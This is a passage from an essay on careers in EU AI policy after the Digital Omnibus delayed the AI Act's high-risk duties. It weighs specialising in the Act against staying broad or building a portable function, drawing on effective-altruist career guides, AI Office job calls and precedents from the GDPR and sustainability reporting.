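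Trainers can therefore still cite the law to sell their courses, but their argument is weaker. Certificates sold as proof of compliance are now harder to market, since the law doesn't require any specific level of AI literacy. The Commission must also publish practical examples, and public bodies may offer their own training. Courses for people who oversee high-risk systems are a safer business, because the separate training duties for users of those systems remain, though they start later.

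The second duty was to register certain systems in a public EU database. Providers can conclude that a system in a sensitive area such as hiring isn't high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission proposed to stop making providers register these systems. Lawmakers kept the registration but removed two items from the form: the summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of countries where it is available.

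This makes little difference to compliance staff. The provider must still write down its full reasoning before it sells the system, which takes far longer than filling in a form, and must show that reasoning to an authority on request. The public loses more, because outsiders can no longer read the summary.

Lawyers who draft contracts have gained some work. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally supply documentation, explain known failures and give the other company technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by clearly ruling out high-risk use. Suppliers of AI models and components must also agree in writing what help they will give, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaking these rules. Companies will want those contracts in place before December 2027.

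### When a one-year contract misses the work

As a hypothetical example, suppose demand for compliance work on Annex III systems peaks in the 12 months before the deadline. Under the original law, the peak would have run from August 2025 to August 2026. With the 16-month delay, it would run from December 2026 to December 2027.

A compliance specialist who started a one-year contract in January 2026 would have expected seven busy months. Because of the delay, the contract now ends in the first month of the new peak in work. Someone with the same skills who starts in January 2027 would be employed for nearly all of that peak.

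The real pattern is probably less sharp. Cautious companies kept preparing for August 2026 until the law changed, so some specialists were busy that spring. Those companies won't pay for the same work twice, which should lower the 2027 peak.

The Omnibus also shortens the gap between the deadlines for Annex III systems and Annex I products from a year to eight months. On the same assumption, one peak would have ended as the next began under the original dates, but the peaks now overlap from August to December 2027. A consultancy that serves both markets could be short of people in those months after a quiet 2026, so it would benefit from recruiting before that summer.

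### Claims about demand since the delay

Companies that sell compliance services have an interest in playing down the delay. In *EN 18286* (2026), published five days before the Omnibus entered into force, the testing and certification company SGS welcomed the new quality management standard and described regulatory expectations as increasingly demanding. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, Brinsa (2026) argued that the EU had not delayed the duty to prove what an AI system does. As evidence, he cited the inclusion of enforcement priorities and recent incidents on the September agenda of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act.

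Brinsa is right that authorities can already enforce large parts of the Act. But we can learn little from an agenda about how many cases the authorities have, and even less about whether companies are hiring.

Vacancy figures would be better evidence, but totals can be misleading. A company may advertise for an AI governance manager because it uses more AI, worries about data protection or must label generated images. A rise in such vacancies since November 2025 wouldn't prove the delay did no harm, and a fall might only reflect a weak job market.

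A more useful comparison would be between vacancies for high-risk compliance and vacancies for work on general-purpose models, where the deadlines didn't move. If high-risk vacancies fell behind after the Commission's proposal, the delay would be a likely cause. Even this comparison could understate the effect, since companies had been calling for a pause since the summer of 2025 and some may have stopped hiring before the proposal appeared. Surveys of a professional association's members undercount people who lost their contracts and left the field, because those people are less likely to answer.

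## Whether to build a policy career on one law

A specialist can lose her income because of a delay, or keep her job but lose her influence over what AI companies do. In 2023, after farmers' protests in Brussels, the Commission dropped an animal welfare reform that would have banned cages for about 300 million farm animals, according to current and former Commission staff in *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026). Most Commission staff have posts for life, so the officials who had worked on the reform probably kept their salaries but lost most of the effect of their work. A consultant may earn good money from the AI Act's delay without making anyone safer, for example by advising the maker of a hiring tool to launch before December 2027 and stay exempt.

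### What career guides advised

The "EAs" in that title are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have written much of the public advice on careers in EU AI policy.

The first guides on the movement's forum were written in 2019, before the AI Act. They compared EU institutions with national administrations and slightly favoured starting in a national one, because it is easier for officials to move from a capital to Brussels than back. By 2022 and 2023, the guides had turned to the Act's draft text, its standards and its enforcement. They still covered other options, such as export controls on chip-making machines, and some authors expected US policy to be the better choice for many readers. The later guides also described a revision of the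 Act as a career target, but one more than five years away.

The advice became more urgent once lawmakers had agreed on the Act. The anonymous *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024) urged readers to join the AI Office as soon as it existed, arguing that there would be "a lot of path dependency", meaning that early choices would be hard to reverse. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), published on the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, made the same case and promised early staff a chance at leadership roles.

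The Omnibus was a hard test of some of this advice. Lawmakers revised the Act less than two years after it entered into force, before the high-risk duties had applied. The February 2024 guide had described standards work as useful only for people who could join at once, because the discussion would last about 12 months. More than two years later, most of the standards were unfinished. The guide had also predicted an enormous role for national authorities, but the Omnibus moved some of their most prominent cases to Brussels. It did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, which were the main reason these authors cared about the Act. Readers who followed the advice because they were worried about catastrophic risk have therefore lost much less than those who followed it into high-risk compliance.

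Newer career advice hardly addresses the delay. Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs and places them in European institutions, published a fundraising appeal on 20 November 2025, the day after the Commission proposed the delay. Talos based its case on the EU's binding rules for the most advanced models. Commission staff made their case in February 2026, and neither text discusses the delay. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a page of European career resources that lists nothing dated after 2022, and BlueDot acknowledges that it lacks expertise on the subject.

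### Specialising in the Act

The argument for specialising has four steps:

1. Few people understand both AI and the Act.
2. Regulators and companies need such people, so they will pay for them.
3. The first people to arrive will settle the methods and priorities that later staff inherit.
4. An early specialist can therefore expect both a secure living and unusual influence.

Europe has a shortage of people working on AI governance. Talos Network calls the field there "still thin relative to the scale of the problem", and recruiters for the AI Office have also encountered the shortage.

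There is also some evidence for the specialists' claim that a few early hires can steer enforcement. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is increasingly influential there. He contrasts this focus with a tradition of AI ethics built on human rights, whose followers have reason to object. The article is a journalist's commentary, though, and "links" could mean anything from a career grant to a few meetings.

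The weakest step in the argument for specialising is the assumption that a need for experts will create paid jobs. Some regulators were desperately short of experts but had no budget for them, and lawmakers moved the deadline, so a company that needed an expert in 2026 may not need one until 2027. The delay didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, which is a good reason to specialise for people who evaluate those models or advise their developers, but doesn't help someone who spent two years learning the rules for recruitment software.

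A commenter on the Talos appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce AI risk than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni since 2022 have moved into roles that contribute directly to AI safety, which shows that employers wanted them but not whether they do more than others would have. The Commission staff argue that taking a government job generally makes a real difference because the next candidate would probably have very different priorities. They estimate that roughly two dozen effective altruists work in the EU institutions, when the Commission alone has about 32,000 staff. Their argument is convincing for an obscure unit that funds pandemic research, but much less so for the AI safety unit if Bertuzzi is right, because the next candidate there may well share the same priorities.

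### Staying broad or working elsewhere

The case for breadth is that a legislature can change any law it has passed, which makes detailed knowledge of the old text less valuable. Someone with several career options can then move more easily than someone with only one.

The Commission staff describe a career in which people join the EU as permanent officials and stay free to change subjects. Their post publicised an open competition for graduate-level jobs, the first since 2019. It offered 1,490 places on a reserve list from which EU institutions recruit, compared with 147 last time. If about 25,000 people applied, as in 2019, roughly 6% would reach the list. The staff thought about a third of those would get a job, or about 2% of applicants. They also expected more applicants than in 2019, which would lower both percentages. Starting pay is about €6,000 a month after tax.

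A permanent post protects income about as well as any job can, but it may bring little influence. The same source describes most Commission jobs as "fairly low impact" and says that a few units hold most of the power over technical decisions, such as which tests AI companies must run. Officials can change subjects in theory, but in practice their first unit affects which ones they join later. Someone who joins to work on AI but starts in fisheries may end up with a secure career in the wrong field.

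Others would leave EU law altogether. In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit close to effective altruism, considers the US federal government likely to be the world's most consequential AI regulator, since it has jurisdiction over the leading developers and much of the chip supply chain. But the guide also warns of low job security, high turnover and jobs that depend on which party holds power. An American who chooses Washington over Brussels would be less exposed to amendments to EU law but more exposed to election results. Most Europeans don't have this option, because most federal roles require US citizenship. In *European Union, AI Office*, 80,000 Hours also puts the Office among the promising places to work on advanced AI.

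Think tanks are a more realistic alternative for Europeans. In September 2026, the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* listed jobs at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, writing regulatory submissions and building coalitions with policymakers. Reopening a law creates more of this work, but the salaries usually depend on donors.

Supporters of breadth tend to understate how much detailed knowledge of a law matters when lawmakers reopen it. When they reopened the Act, the most useful people already knew it well enough to see how a changed definition of "safety component" would affect a lift or a toy. A generalist could have learned that eventually, but the institutions negotiated the final deal in a few months. Breadth therefore protects a career much better against a law that shrinks or disappears than against one that lawmakers keep amending.

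### The chance of another amendment

The Commission almost certainly isn't finished revising its digital laws. It planned to review the AI Act's implementation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the British technology trade association techUK. It has also begun a Digital Fitness Check, an inquiry into the combined effect of EU digital rules. Digital Policy Alert describes this as the second step of simplification after the Omnibus and gives 11 March 2026 as the end of the consultation.

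More recent statements go further. In the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published on 4 November 2026, Virkkunen plans a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation, including laws that, like the AI Act, apply across all sectors. *Releasing the handbrake on Europe's growth*, an opinion piece in ECO News written on the Commission's behalf, pledges a review of all EU law by the end of 2029.

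The Act also still faces outside pressure. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers its demands on high-risk systems excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Neither industry nor digital-rights groups have much reason to defend the current text. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry still finds deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it has gone too far.

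An amendment could also add work. The Omnibus added two bans while postponing other duties. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) promises further simplification, but its opening page also lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among recent threats, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. The next revision might create work for specialists in general-purpose models even if specialists in high-risk systems lose work again.

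The Omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the Annex III duties begin on 2 December. Lawmakers could move faster if they were only changing a date, especially if the standards were late again. Some change to the Act before 2030 looks likely, and another delay to Annex III looks possible but less likely than not.

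### Sustainability reporting and data protection

Two other EU laws show how differently a career built on one law can turn out. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, was to make about 50,000 companies publish audited information on their environmental and social effects. Accounting firms and consultancies trained staff for it. In April 2025 lawmakers postponed reporting by two years for companies that hadn't yet started. In early 2026 they limited the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which removed most companies from it.

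People who had specialised in sustainability reporting for smaller companies never got the postponed work. Official labour statistics don't separate this work from other accounting and consulting, so nobody knows how many jobs were lost. AI Act specialists who treat December 2027 as a guarantee risk the same outcome.

The reporting law is an imperfect warning, because lawmakers could shrink it by raising two company-size thresholds. The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system does, not on the size of the company, so a cut on that scale would mean removing whole uses, such as hiring or credit assessment, from the list, which would be a more visible political choice. The Commission also proposed the reporting law's smaller scope on the same day as its delay, so attentive specialists had a year's notice. The equivalent cuts in the Digital Omnibus on AI are already law, and they are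 much smaller.

Data protection is an encouraging precedent for building a career on one law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. In 2019 the International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered one. That figure overstates the number of jobs, since one consultant can serve dozens of organisations and many officers have other duties, but the profession hardly existed in most member states before the law.

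The AI Act has no equivalent post. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, but these can be existing staff, such as a recruiter who checks a hiring tool's rankings. The GDPR also applies to nearly every organisation in Europe, but most of them will never provide a high-risk AI system.

The GDPR was also reopened later in its life than the AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 package includes changes to it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), but data protection specialists had about seven years before that to become an established part of companies.

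### Specialising in a function

A person can also specialise in a kind of work, such as investigating companies, assessing products or evaluating models, and treat the AI Act as one place to use it. The reasoning is that these skills take years to acquire and many employers want them, while a capable person can learn a law's main provisions in months. If lawmakers delay the Act, she can use the same skill elsewhere.

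Fewer people publicly advocate this position than the other two, though Commission staff come close to advocating it when they note that trainees with a background in law, economics or a technical field are more likely to stay on than political scientists. The jobs the Commission advertised at the AI Office in July 2026 are better evidence.

| Function | What it counts for in the AI Office call | Who else needs it |
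|---|---|---|
| Competition law | A legal officer's required experience | Competition authorities, law firms |
| Product safety law | A legal officer's required experience | Manufacturers, assessment bodies |
| Market surveillance | An advantage for legal officers and technology specialists | National product regulators |
| Audit | A technology specialism, and part of a legal officer's required experience | Certification and audit firms |
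| Model evaluation | A technology specialism and a core task | AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute |

Legal officers need two years of relevant experience with a master's degree in law, or three with a bachelor's. The experience can be in EU digital legislation, competition law or product safety law, but it must include hands-on monitoring, assessments, audits or investigations. A competition lawyer who has represented companies under investigation would qualify if she also learned the AI Act. Someone who has spent two years writing think-tank papers on the Act probably wouldn't, even if she knows it well. She might instead apply as a technology specialist in social research or forecasting.

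Of the four profiles, only the legal officer's explicitly requires knowledge of the AI Act. For operations specialists, even an understanding of AI policy is optional, though an advantage. Private employers seem to think similarly. *Europe’s scale-ups are raising and hiring to build AI* reports that the consultancy Axipro found that 71.5% of AI governance job advertisements in eight EU countries didn't mention the Act.

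Model evaluators already move between employers that are subject to different laws. Early recruits to the AI safety unit included Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer. People have also moved in the other direction.

A portable skill can lead someone away from the problem she cares about. If the AI work runs out, a product-safety lawyer may spend the next five years on toys and lifts. If she later returned to join the AI Office, other people would already have set its priorities. Product-safety experience is still relevant to the Act, because its high-risk rules follow the model of EU product law, with standards, conformity assessment and market surveillance. That experience suits anyone who wants to supervise medical devices or machinery, but it is less useful to someone whose main worry is catastrophic risk from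 advanced models.

For that person, the choice of function matters a lot. A competition lawyer who doesn't get into the AI Office can make a good living at a national authority but might never work on an AI case. If a model evaluator doesn't get in, she can do much the same work in London or at an AI company, although at a company she would have to consider whether she was also helping to build the systems she worries about.
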